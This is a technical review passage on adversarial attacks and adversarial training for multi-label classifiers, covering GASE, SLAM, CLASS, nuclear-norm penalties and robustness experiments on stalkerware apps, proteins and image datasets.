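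Zhang and Zhang also give a bound for classifiers with a limited nuclear norm. It contains the norm and not the rank, so it doesn't need the doubtful step in Yang and colleagues' proof. On clean data, it supports the nuclear-norm penalty more firmly than Theorem 1 does. Zhang and Zhang's follow-up, *Tight and Fast Bounds for Multi-Label Learning* (2025), proves bounds that shrink faster as the number of examples grows if the loss is smooth, but again only for unperturbed inputs.

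For linear classifiers, one can bound the adversarial risk by treating the labels separately. A joint attack on all labels can't raise the summed loss by more than separate attacks on each label would (1.25 against 1.71 in the two-label example), so the sum of Awasthi and colleagues' bound over the labels also bounds the joint adversarial risk. One example has 483 examples, 16 labels, inputs and weight vectors of length at most 1, a Euclidean budget of 0.1 and the logistic loss. With 95% confidence, the adversarial risk then exceeds the summed worst-case training losses by at most about 7, while the highest possible loss is 22.

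That is a real limit, unlike the 43 that Theorem 1 allows on a scale of 17, but it is still too weak to show that the classifier has learned anything. With weights this small, the training part can't go below about 5.5, so the total is at least about 12.5. That is more than the loss of 11.1 for a classifier that gives every label a probability of one half. The calculation also treats each label separately, so low rank does not improve the bound.

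## Finding the worst-case sample when there are many labels

The bounds on adversarial risk all start from the worst-case empirical loss, and adversarial training can lower that loss only if it finds a damaging perturbation for each training example. When an input has one label, the most damaging perturbation is the one that does most to make the classifier predict that label incorrectly. With many labels, one perturbation may raise the total loss the most, another may cause more labels to be predicted incorrectly, and a third may harm the ranking of the inputs more.

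### Attacks on chosen labels

Much of the later work builds on the attacks of Song and colleagues, in which the attacker names the labels to change and the labels to keep. Their most successful attack on yes-or-no predictions, ML-CW, looks for a short perturbation and adds a penalty for every label that is still on the wrong side of its threshold from the attacker's point of view:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\| + \lambda \sum_j \max\big(0,\, v_j(x+\delta)\big).$$

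Here $v_j$ is how far the score of label $j$ falls short of the attacker's goal. The weight $\lambda$ rises tenfold after a failed attempt and halves after a successful one. ML-DeepFool, a second attack, treats every score as linear, solves the resulting equations and repeats from the new point.

Song and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs from VOC2012, trying to change two labels in each and keep the other 18. ML-CW failed on 1.7% of the labels it was supposed to change, with a typical pixel change of 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 255. ML-DeepFool failed on 87.5% with much larger pixel changes, and a single gradient-sign step failed on 94%. When the goal was to flip all 20 labels, ML-CW failed on 5.2%, and its typical pixel change grew to 10.

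Single-step attacks also did badly in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine attacks that try to make a classifier predict as many labels as possible. On COCO, a photograph collection with 80 labels, PGD made one classifier predict all 80 labels in 68% of the images. PGD with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients, did so in every image. The single-step attack reached two labels in only 4% of the images. The momentum attack took steps five times as large as PGD's, which may explain part of its lead. The single-step attack could change pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a tight limit on pixel changes doesn't explain its failure. Single-step training worked reasonably well on CIFAR-10, but these results make it a doubtful choice when there are many labels.

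### Making as many labels wrong as possible

To measure attackability, the search has to find the largest set of labels that a single allowed perturbation can make the classifier get wrong. This combines a yes-or-no choice of whether to target each label with a continuous choice of perturbation.

Yang and colleagues call this problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The difficulty arises even with linear classifiers, where making one label wrong requires $\delta$ to satisfy one linear inequality. With a large budget, the task is to find a $\delta$ that satisfies as many of these inequalities as possible, which is a standard NP-hard problem. With a neural network, even deciding whether a single $\delta$ can make a given set of labels wrong is hard, because the scores are not linear.

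Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE), the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, avoids trying every set by adding one label at a time. It starts with an empty set $S$ and no perturbation, then repeats these steps:

1. For each label outside $S$, compute the ratio of its margin to the length of its gradient at the current perturbed input:

$$d_j = \frac{|y_j h_j(x+\delta)|}{\|\nabla h_j(x+\delta)\|_2}.$$

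2. Pick a label at random from those with the smallest ratios and add it to $S$.
3. Run a targeted attack, normally PGD, that looks for a small perturbation that makes every label in $S$ wrong. This becomes the new $\delta$.
4. Stop if $\delta$ has used up the budget or $S$ contains every label.

The average size of $S$ over the test inputs is the estimate of attackability.

In the earlier example with weights $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$, both margins are 1.2 and both ratios are 0.24. If GASE picks the first label, the targeted attack brings its score to zero with the perturbation $(-0.144, -0.192)$. This has length 0.24, which is below the budget of 0.3, so the search continues. The second label's ratio is still 0.24 because its weights are perpendicular to the perturbation. GASE adds this label, but attacking both labels needs a perturbation of length 0.34, which exceeds the budget and ends the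 search. The printed algorithm would return both labels, so the last one must be removed before counting. If both labels had weights $(3,4)$, the first attack would also bring the second score to zero, and the second ratio would drop to 0. This is why GASE recomputes the ratios in every round.

The ratios save a lot of work. Plain greedy search runs a separate attack for every candidate label in every round, to see which one adds least to the perturbation. With $m$ labels it needs

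$$(m+1)k - \frac{k(k-1)}{2} - 1$$

attacks before its set reaches $k$ labels, while GASE needs $k-1$. For 20 labels and $k=4$, that is 77 attacks against three.

### How good the greedy search is

Yang and colleagues also give a guarantee for greedy search. They score a set by

$$\psi(S) = |S| - g(S),$$

where $g(S)$ is the squared length of the shortest perturbation that attacks its labels. According to their Lemma 1, a randomised greedy search achieves at least a quarter of the best possible score. They claim the same kind of guarantee for GASE.

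A guarantee of a quarter of the best score is weak. If the best set has 12 labels and requires a perturbation of length 0.3, its score is 11.91, and the lemma guarantees only three labels. The score also depends on the units, because it subtracts a squared length from a count. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the squared length can reach the thousands and far exceed the number of labels.

The proof also has a gap. It replaces the scores with linear approximations, and it assumes that adding a label to the set being flipped never increases the squared size of the perturbation by less when the set is larger. This assumption fails for labels with similar weights. When two labels both have the weights $(3,4)$, flipping either one alone requires a perturbation of squared size $0.24^2 = 0.0576$, but once one has flipped, flipping the other requires no further perturbation. The theorem that Yang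 and colleagues cite for this step establishes only a weaker property. Yet they expect GASE to benefit from this same situation, in which attacking one label also flips a correlated label.

Greedy search can find far fewer labels to flip than the budget allows. Suppose a perturbation of 0.25 in one direction flips ten labels, and a perturbation of 0.2 in the opposite direction flips an eleventh. With a budget of 0.3, a search that always picks the label needing the smallest perturbation starts with the eleventh and can't add any other, so it finds one label instead of ten. Picking at random among several labels that need small perturbations makes this less likely.

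Yang and colleagues compared GASE with four other searches on stalkerware apps, proteins, photographs and satellite pictures, and GASE did well. One of the four was plain greedy search. Random search adds labels without looking at their ratios. Oblivious search attacks each label separately, then takes the ones that needed the smallest perturbations, even if they combine badly. Loss-guided search increases the total loss until it has used up the budget.

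GASE and plain greedy search flipped clearly more labels than the other three methods, especially with small budgets. GASE matched plain greedy search and sometimes beat it. Swapping PGD for another targeted attack on the stalkerware data gave similar results. None of the four searches is exact, so the comparison doesn't show how many labels GASE misses. An exact search could show this for the stalkerware classifier, which is linear and has only 16 labels. It would require solving 65,535 small convex problems per app.

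### The highest loss and the most errors

The poor result of loss-guided search matters for adversarial training because ordinary PGD training also searches by increasing the total loss. This search can miss errors, as the two-label example showed. A label that the classifier already gets wrong can also misdirect it. Suppose that the first two of three labels have margins of 0.5, and the third has a margin of $-1$, so the classifier already gets it wrong. The gradients of the margins are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-3,0)$, and the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of at most 1. Each label's loss is the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is above 1.

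| Perturbation | Margins | Total hinge loss | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| (0.95, −0.32) | 1.45, 0.18, −3.85 | 5.7 | 1 |
| (0.86, −0.51) | 1.36, −0.01, −3.58 | 5.6 | 2 |
| (−0.7, −0.7) | −0.2, −0.2, 1.1 | 2.4 | 2 |

The perturbation in the second row has the highest loss within the budget, but it makes no additional label wrong. Most of its loss comes from pushing the third label, which is already wrong, further from the right answer. Turning the perturbation slightly, as in the third row, makes the second label wrong too but lowers the loss a little. The last perturbation makes the first two labels wrong and corrects the third, so it has more errors than the unperturbed input but a lower loss. Two errors are the maximum here, because the first label is wrong only if the first coordinate is at most $-0.5$, and the third stays wrong only if that coordinate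 is at least $-1/3$.

Yang and colleagues also say that loss-guided search is weak because it pushes labels that are already wrong further from the right answer. But they compared the searches only on inputs whose labels were all correct at the start, so the attack itself must have flipped the labels that it then pushed further.

The gradient of the logistic loss supports this explanation. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct decision on label $j$. The gradient of the total loss is then

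$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_j (1-p_j)\, \nabla_x (y_j h_j(x)).$$

A label that the classifier gets right with confidence has almost no weight in this sum. A label's weight grows as its margin falls and keeps growing after the label has flipped, so the attack uses more and more of its budget on labels that can't add to the number of errors.

### Spending a small budget

An attacker can avoid this by targeting the opposite of every current prediction and lowering the loss on those targets. Each label's weight is then $p_j$ instead of $1-p_j$, where $p_j$ now stands for the probability of the original decision, so the weight falls once the label has flipped. But labels far from their thresholds now have the highest weights, so an attack with a small budget moves many of them without flipping them.

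*Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, a thesis by van Thiel at Delft University of Technology, examines how attacks waste perturbation on labels they fail to flip. In one example with 80 labels, the attack left 14 with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of the threshold. When van Thiel varied the number of targets, attacking fewer labels often flipped more in total. At the best number of targets, about 60% of them flipped.

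Van Thiel proposes two remedies. The first, SLAM, changes the loss to a mix of the logistic loss and a linear loss, which is the probability of the original decision. The attack lowers both losses. The linear loss gives label $j$ the weight $p_j(1-p_j)$, which is highest when $p_j$ is at the threshold.

| Probability of the original decision | Weight when raising the training loss | Weight when lowering the loss towards opposite labels | Weight with the linear loss |
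|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 (flipped) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The first column of weights assumes that the original decision was correct. SLAM mixes a linear loss and a logistic loss in proportions that depend on the budget. It estimates how many labels the budget can flip, using a curve fitted to trial attacks on the same classifier. When the estimate is low, the linear loss gets most of the weight and the attack concentrates on labels near their thresholds. When the estimate is high, the logistic loss gets up to half the weight.

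The other remedy, CLASS, keeps the logistic loss but attacks only some of the labels, about 1.66 times the number expected to flip. It scores candidate labels by how close they are to their thresholds and, optionally, by how strongly their probabilities move together under attack. Finding the best set under this score is also NP-hard, so CLASS builds the set step by step with a four-label lookahead.

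The table gives the average number of flipped labels across 100 images for several classifiers and budgets. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. ASL is a classifier trained with the asymmetric loss of Ben-Baruch and colleagues, Query2Label is a transformer-based classifier, and NUS-WIDE is a set of web photographs with 81 labels. The CLASS figures use only the distance to the threshold.

| Classifier and data | Budget | All labels | SLAM | CLASS |
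|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, COCO | 0.001 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| ASL, COCO | 0.006 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 0.014 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 22.3 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 0.011 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

CLASS flipped up to 131% more labels than the attack on all labels, and SLAM up to 61% more. The 131% gain is in the first row, where the budget is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, too small for the file to store. At 0.006, or one and a half steps, CLASS's gain fell to 6%. SLAM's largest gain is in the last row, where the budget is nearly three steps, so it is more relevant in practice. On NUS-WIDE, CLASS did worse than the attack on all labels against ASL, whose probabilities poorly predicted which labels would flip.

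None of these classifiers had a defence. A budget that flips 40 of an undefended classifier's labels may flip only a few after adversarial training, so the gains at small budgets could matter more for robust classifiers.

Van Thiel counts every changed prediction as a success, even when the attack corrects a wrong label. By that count, the perturbation $(-0.7,-0.7)$ in the three-label example scores three, although it leaves only two labels wrong. The number of wrong labels is the better measure for adversarial training.

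### Consistent labels and reusable perturbations

A perturbation that flips many labels can make the predicted labels contradict each other. If an attack removes "vehicle" but leaves "car", a simple check would detect the attack. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, therefore expand the set of target labels until the result is consistent. They arrange the labels in a tree using the dictionary database WordNet. When the attack turns off a label, it also turns off the more specific labels below it, and any more general label above it that has no other active label below it.

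Keeping the remaining labels fixed is difficult. The obvious method adds a second loss for them, but its gradient often points almost opposite to the gradient for the targets, so the two largely cancel. Mahmood and Elhamifar remove the conflict by projection. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the other labels, they multiply the attack direction by

$$I - \frac{gg^\top}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

which removes the part of the perturbation that would change that loss, to first order.

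In a test on NUS-WIDE that targeted pairs of labels with a perturbation budget of 0.01, an attack that ignored the other labels flipped its targets in 99.3% of the images, but the full set of predictions was consistent in only 31.7%. The proposed method flipped its targets in 99.1% of the images, and the full set of predictions was consistent in 91.3%.

Their later paper, *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025), studies universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. With $m$ labels, learning a separate pattern for every target set would take $2^m$ patterns, so Mahmood and Elhamifar learn one per label and add up those for the targeted labels.

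Patterns learned separately don't combine well. On 100 labels from the OpenImages collection, they worked on 97.6% of images for a single label, 29.6% for sums of two and none for sums of ten. Adding random amounts of the other patterns while learning each one helps them work in combination. Sums of 20 patterns learned this way flipped all 20 target labels in 95.2% of images, compared with 96.8% for a single pattern learned directly for each set of labels. The perturbation budget was 0.05, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

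### Attacks on rankings

Thresholds matter less when people use the scores to rank labels or images. Song and colleagues designed two attacks on the order of the labels within one image. They used both to try to remove "person" from the predicted labels of 100 pictures. The simpler attack only had to move "person" below the other correct labels, and the classifier still predicted it for 98 pictures. The stricter attack also moved it below all the absent labels, and the classifier no longer predicted it for any of the pictures.

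Mean average precision instead depends on how the scores for each label rank the images. *Maximization of Average Precision for Deep Learning with Adversarial Ranking Robustness* (Li, Tong and Yang, 2023) shows that an attack on one image can damage this ranking without changing accuracy. In the paper's example, a truck detector trained with TRADES keeps an accuracy of 0.9 while its average precision falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

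A list of ten images can produce these numbers. Suppose two of them show trucks and rank first and second, but only the first scores above the threshold. Accuracy is 90% and average precision is 1. An attack then moves the second truck to the bottom of the list. The classifier had already missed it, so accuracy stays at 90%, but average precision falls to $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \frac{2}{10}) = 0.6$. Pushing a wrong label further from the right answer can therefore do real harm to a ranking without adding any errors. If mean average precision is the measure that counts, the effort that loss-guided search seems to waste on such labels may be useful.

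Adversarial training for rankings has a complication: the worst change to one image depends on the scores of all the others. A direct approach would perturb the whole collection together to make average precision as low as possible. Li and colleagues object that real attackers usually change one image at a time. In their method, AdAP, PGD attacks each image separately with an ordinary loss, and only the training loss looks at the whole list. It combines a smooth substitute for average precision on clean images with a penalty for changes in the ranking. To compute the penalty, they turn the scores into probabilities of ranking first,

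$$P_i = \frac{e^{h(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{h(x_j)}},$$

and measure how far these probabilities for the clean images differ from those for the perturbed images. Both parts involve sums over the entire dataset, so the algorithm keeps running averages from batch to batch.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report average precision more than 4% higher than TRADES under PGD, and 7% higher on clean images. They tested the method on yes-or-no tasks, such as telling trucks from everything else, and say it extends easily to the mean over many labels.

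### Choosing the attack for training

Maximizing the total loss is the natural choice for the inner step of adversarial training, because it matches the worst-case empirical loss and takes only one PGD run per example. Danskin's theorem also requires the attack and the weight update to use the same loss. In the three-label example, however, the first label has a margin of 1.45 at the perturbation with the highest total loss. Its hinge loss is therefore zero, and the update does nothing to protect it, although a different perturbation could flip it.

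Training on the sample with the most errors would correct this, but the weight update would still need a smooth loss, because the number of errors changes only at the thresholds and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. At $(-0.7,-0.7)$, the first two labels contribute to that loss, but the third has a margin of 1.1 and contributes nothing. The third label is the one that the classifier gets wrong on the clean input, and training on this sample alone would never correct it, so the batches should include clean examples as well. Still, maximizing errors instead of the loss in the attack did remove robust overfitting in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, though for classifiers that pick one class.

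GASE would also make training much slower, because a neural network needs a separate backward pass for each ratio. With 20 labels, adding four of them takes 74 backward passes for the ratios and 28 for four seven-step attacks, compared with seven for ordinary PGD. Including the weight update, each training step would take about 13 times as much computation. Universal patterns would take less computation per image, but they would need relearning as the classifier changes, and they are not the worst case for any particular image. Restricting the search to consistent labels would leave out some damaging perturbations, so it makes sense only if something else detects inconsistent labels.

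Yang and colleagues used GASE to evaluate their adversarially trained classifiers. They did the training with a standard software toolbox and don't say that the samples came from GASE. Van Thiel suggests training on the SLAM and CLASS samples as future work, and Mahmood and Elhamifar test their perturbations only as attacks. Li and colleagues trained with their ranking objective, but they generated the samples by running ordinary PGD on each image.

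## Adversarial training tested on four multi-label datasets

Based on their theorems, Yang and colleagues recommended adversarial training and a nuclear-norm penalty, and they tested both on four datasets. The penalty made classifiers much harder to attack. Adversarial training alone had little effect, but combining the two worked best.

### Data and classifiers

| Dataset | Examples | Labels | Labels per example | Classifier | Clean micro-F1 | Clean macro-F1 |
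|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkerware apps | 966 | 16 | 2.07 | Linear SVM | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Proteins (Genbase) | 662 | 27 | 1.25 | Linear SVM | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Photographs (VOC2012) | 17,125 | 20 | 1.39 | Inception-V3 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Satellite images (Planet) | 40,479 | 17 | 2.87 | Inception-V3 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained by minimising the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The apps came from a security company's mobile antivirus service, and their features are word weights from each app's description and indicators of the phone services it uses. The protein features are zeros and ones that show which molecular signatures are present.

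For the images, Yang and colleagues replaced the last layer of Inception-V3, a deep convolutional network, with one logistic output per label. They used half of each dataset for training, 30% for validation and 20% for testing.

### Four ways of training

They trained versions of each classifier with no defence, with adversarial samples only, with the penalty only, and with both, and varied the penalty's strength. For the image networks, the penalty applied only to the last layer's weights. They then used GASE, their greedy search, to estimate how many labels an attacker could make wrong at each perturbation budget. They call these flipped labels, but the count includes labels the classifier got wrong before the attack.

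On all four datasets, changing the penalty affected attackability much more than adding adversarial samples did. A second image network, ResNet50, showed a similar pattern. The stalkerware classifier also did when GASE used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation, instead of PGD.

Adversarial training hardly changed performance on clean data, while a strong penalty clearly lowered it. Yang and colleagues plot the effect of adversarial training on attackability but give no numbers, so its exact size is unknown.

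### What the penalty gained and cost

A follow-up paper, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021), gives more precise figures for the penalty, listing the average number of wrong labels under attack for three of the datasets. The table combines these counts with the first paper's clean F1 scores for the same penalty strengths. Both papers use the same kinds of classifier and the same train-test proportions, but the trained classifiers may not be identical.

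| Dataset and Euclidean budget | Penalty strength | Wrong labels under attack | Clean micro-F1 | Clean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkerware, 0.5 | None | 13.5 | 0.760 | 0.662 |
| | 0.0001 | 10.8 | 0.764 | 0.646 |
| | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.752 | 0.620 |
| | 0.01 | 4.3 | 0.600 | 0.343 |
| VOC2012, 10 | None | 10.8 | 0.827 | 0.736 |
| | 0.001 | 9.3 | 0.825 | 0.736 |
| | 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.819 | 0.709 |
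| | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.602 | 0.143 |
| Planet, 2 | None | 13.1 | 0.822 | 0.361 |
| | 0.001 | 11.6 | 0.823 | 0.360 |
| | 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.819 | 0.347 |
| | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.695 | 0.192 |

The stalkerware classifier had the best trade-off between fewer wrong labels and lower macro-F1. A penalty of 0.001 roughly halved the number of wrong labels and lowered macro-F1 by 0.04. On VOC2012, a penalty of 0.01 removed about a fifth of the wrong labels and lowered macro-F1 by 0.03. The penalty covers all the weights of the SVM but only the last layer of the image networks, which may be why it helped less on the photographs.

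The strongest penalty on VOC2012 cut the number of wrong labels from 10.8 to 4.9, but macro-F1 fell from 0.736 to 0.143. With 20 labels, that means the individual F1 scores add up to less than 3. Even if the classifier still recognised two labels perfectly, the other 18 would have an average F1 below 0.05.

This makes the lower attackability less impressive. An attacker can't change the output of a classifier that never predicts a label, and that classifier is wrong only about the labels that are present. Under any attack, it would average 1.39 wrong labels on VOC2012, far fewer than 4.9, with an F1 score of zero. On the stalkerware data it would average 2.07. A classifier can therefore get a lower count of wrong labels by not predicting rare ones, so the count needs to be read alongside the clean F1 score.

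The follow-up paper reports no counts for the proteins, but their clean scores follow the same pattern. Macro-F1 was 0.733 without a penalty, 0.725 at a strength of 0.001, 0.546 at 0.01 and 0.209 at 0.1. A mild penalty can also improve some clean scores. For ResNet50 on the satellite images, a strength of 0.01 raised micro-F1 from 0.778 to 0.795, although macro-F1 fell slightly.

The budgets are hard to compare between datasets. If the photographs have Inception-V3's usual size of 299 by 299 pixels, a Euclidean budget of 10 allows only a small average change, about two and a half brightness steps per pixel value. For the apps, Yang and colleagues did not limit the range of the perturbed features, so an attack can produce negative word weights, which no real description has. A protein either has a signature or lacks it, so changing a zero slightly produces a value that no real protein has.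 The results for apps and proteins therefore reflect the geometry of the classifiers more than what someone could do to a real app or molecule.

### Low rank or just small weights?

The nuclear-norm penalty encourages small weights as well as low rank, so its effect may not come from low rank. The follow-up paper compares it with an $L_2$ penalty, which encourages only small weights. Each cell below gives micro-F1 and then macro-F1 under attack.

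| Dataset and budget | No penalty | $L_2$ penalty | Nuclear-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkerware, 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.43 |
| Stalkerware, 0.2 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.20 |
| VOC2012, 0.1 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.33 |
| VOC2012, 1 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.27 / 0.22 |
| Planet, 0.1 | 0.41 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.17 |
| Planet, 1 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.04 |

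On the apps and photographs, the $L_2$ penalty achieved roughly half of the improvement in most cases, and the nuclear norm did better. On the satellite images, the $L_2$ penalty did at least as well as the nuclear norm at both budgets. Low rank may therefore help on some data, but much of the benefit seems to come from smaller weights. Yang and colleagues don't list the clean scores of the penalised classifiers in this comparison, so one penalty may have given up more clean performance than the other. They also left adversarial training out of the comparison.

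Neither penalty made the classifiers strongly robust. On VOC2012, an attack with a budget of 0.1 still cut micro-F1 from 0.83 to 0.56 with the nuclear-norm penalty. Spread evenly over the picture, that budget would change each pixel value by about a fortieth of a brightness step, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store.

### What adversarial training does to an SVM

For the two SVMs, theory offers a partial explanation of why adversarial training did so little. Take one label with weights $w$ and a constant term $b$. As in the two-label example, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore

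$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \max\big(0,\, 1 - y(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b)\big) = \max\big(0,\, 1 - y(w \cdot x + b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_2\big).$$

With weights $(3,4)$, a margin of 0.8 and a budget of 0.3, the loss rises from 0.2 to 1.7. The increase of 1.5 is the budget times the length of the weight vector, and is the same for every example whose clean loss is positive. Adversarial training thus acts much like a penalty on large weights, which an ordinary SVM already includes.

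Such a penalty helps because it favours weights that keep the examples further from the decision threshold. Shrinking all the weights equally wouldn't help, because it would shrink the margins by the same factor.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove an exact equivalence for a slightly different attacker, who has one total budget $c$ to divide among all $n$ training examples:

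$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 \le c} \sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0, 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i+\delta_i) + b)\big) = c\|w\|_2 + \sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big).$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound because each unit of budget raises the total loss by at most $\|w\|_2$. The attacker can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one example whose loss is already positive. The theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, so such an example always exists.

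Adversarial training gives each example its own perturbation budget, which can make the penalty far larger than under a shared budget. With 483 training apps, a shared budget of 0.5 adds about $0.001\|w\|_2$ to the average loss, while separate budgets of 0.5 each can add up to $0.5\|w\|_2$. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative for ordinary noise, which rarely shifts every example in the worst direction at once.

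Training with large separate budgets should markedly change both robustness and clean F1, as a strong explicit penalty does. Yang and colleagues saw little change in either, which suggests that they used a small training budget or a small share of adversarial samples. Well-separated classes could also weaken the effect, because an example whose margin is above $1 + \varepsilon\|w\|_2$ has no loss even under attack and so adds nothing to the penalty. This may apply to the protein dataset, where clean micro-F1 is 0.99.

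A similar result holds for linear regression. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) uses the dual norm $\|\beta\|_*$, which is the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can make to the prediction. With coefficients $\beta$, the worst-case squared error is

$$\big(|y - x \cdot \beta| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) also works out when minimising this error gives the same solution as traditional regularisation.

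### Joint attacks and the nuclear norm

With several labels, a joint attack penalises the weights differently from a separate attack on each label. If the hinge losses of all the labels stay positive, one perturbation can raise their sum by

$$\varepsilon\Big\|\sum_j y_j w_j\Big\|_2.$$

If two labels are both present and their weight vectors each have length 5, the summed weights have length about 7.1 when the vectors are perpendicular and 10 when they are identical. The nuclear norm is 10 for perpendicular vectors and about 7.1 for identical ones. Adversarial training therefore discourages labels from sharing a direction that an attacker could exploit, while the nuclear norm encourages them to share directions. This difference might help explain why the combination worked best, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

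### From perturbed training data to new data

Xu and colleagues also use their equivalence to explain why SVMs do well on new, unperturbed data. They treat each test example as a perturbed copy of a training example with the same label. If every test example lies within distance $c$ of its matching training example, the average test loss is at most the average training loss plus $c\|w\|_2$. They prove that the share of test examples with such a match approaches 100% as the dataset grows.

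This result directly links worst-case training loss to performance on new data, but only in the limit. The proof divides the input space into small cells and requires the training and test sets to fill them in similar proportions. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. For app descriptions with many different words, a few hundred examples are far too few to fill them.

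### Why the image networks gained so little

The SVM argument doesn't apply to Inception-V3, and PGD training worked much better on CIFAR-10, so the small effect on VOC2012 and the satellite images needs another explanation.

Yang and colleagues don't report several details that could settle the matter: the training budget, the share of adversarial samples in each batch, and the attack that produced those samples. They describe PGD as the targeted attack inside GASE, but they may have used a different attack in training. It is also unclear whether training updated the whole network or mainly the new last layer. If it updated mainly the last layer, the earlier layers would still compute the same fragile features, and training on adversarial samples could do little to make them more robust.

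On CIFAR-10, even a small perturbation budget in training lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. Adversarial training left Inception-V3's clean performance almost unchanged, so the training perturbations may have been much smaller than the ones GASE used in testing.

The choice of attack could also matter, especially at small budgets. Van Thiel attacked an undefended classifier on VOC2007, an older dataset with the same number of labels as VOC2012. With a budget of about one brightness step, an attack on all 20 labels flipped an average of 1.2 of them, while an attack on a selected subset flipped 2.3. At eight steps, the attack on all labels flipped about 18. A generic attack could therefore produce weak training samples at a small budget but adequate ones at a larger budget.

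These explanations are compatible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. It shows that one form of adversarial training, whose details are unspecified, added little robustness, which is weak evidence against adversarial training with a well-chosen budget and a strong attack.

### Later studies

Few later studies seem to have adversarially trained multi-label classifiers on non-medical data and reported both clean and robust performance. Even attacks on multi-label classifiers have received much less attention than attacks on single-label ones, as Mahmood and Elhamifar noted in 2024.

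*MultiGuard* (2022), a certified defence, adds random Gaussian noise to training images from datasets including VOC2007 and COCO. The noise makes the defence substantially more robust, but training on these noisy images is not adversarial training because the noise does not depend on the classifier's loss.

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) used adversarial training on COCO, though apparently with one label per image. An undefended network had 77.3% accuracy and almost no robustness. Adversarial training clearly improved one measure of robustness but barely changed another, and a different regularisation method gave better overall results without adversarial samples. The "person" class made up 31.4% of the data, but weighting the classes equally did not make adversarial training much more useful.

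The paper's tentative explanation is that many images contained objects from several classes, which left little distance between the classes. A multi-label classifier avoids part of this problem because it can predict both "person" and "sheep" for the same image. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training would fail on COCO with multiple labels.

*Multi-Label Black-box Attacks via Evolutionary Structured Many-objective Adversarial Perturbations*, an anonymous manuscript, calls adversarial training mostly unexplored for tabular data. It uses the term to mean learning the attack itself and doesn't report a classifier trained to resist it. On about 20 test proteins from Genbase, its attack reduced one neural network's micro-F1 from 0.979 to zero. The share of wrong label decisions would make this complete failure look mild, since it was only 4.7%, or about 1.3 of the 27 labels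 per protein. That is close to the average number of labels a protein has, so the network had apparently stopped predicting any labels.

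## Correlated labels and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

In their follow-up paper, Yang and colleagues trace part of a multi-label classifier's weakness to its learning that certain labels occur together, which normally makes it more accurate.

Suppose apps that record calls usually read messages too. A classifier with few examples of the message label can then use evidence from the call label. In a linear classifier, this means giving the two labels similar weight vectors. Many image classifiers are designed to link labels in this way. Zhu and colleagues list designs that pass information between labels through a correlation matrix. Some designs fix the matrix in advance, some learn it, and some compute it for each image.

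Labels that rely on the same evidence are also easier to attack together. In the earlier two-label example, a perturbation of length 0.24 could flip both labels if their weights were identical, but perpendicular weights raised the required length to 0.34. Yang and colleagues say an attack transfers when a perturbation that flips one label also flips another. In *To Encourage or to Restrict*, the abstract of a talk at the Saudi university KAUST, Zhuo Yang recommends encouraging links between labels for clean accuracy and restricting them for robustness.

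### The transfer term

For a linear classifier with weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and an example $z = (x, y)$, the transfer term is

$$T(W, z) = \max_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,m\}} \Big\| \sum_{j \in S} y_j w_j \Big\|_2.$$

The maximum is attained by the set of labels whose signed weight vectors have the longest sum. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the summed hinge loss by at most $\varepsilon T$.

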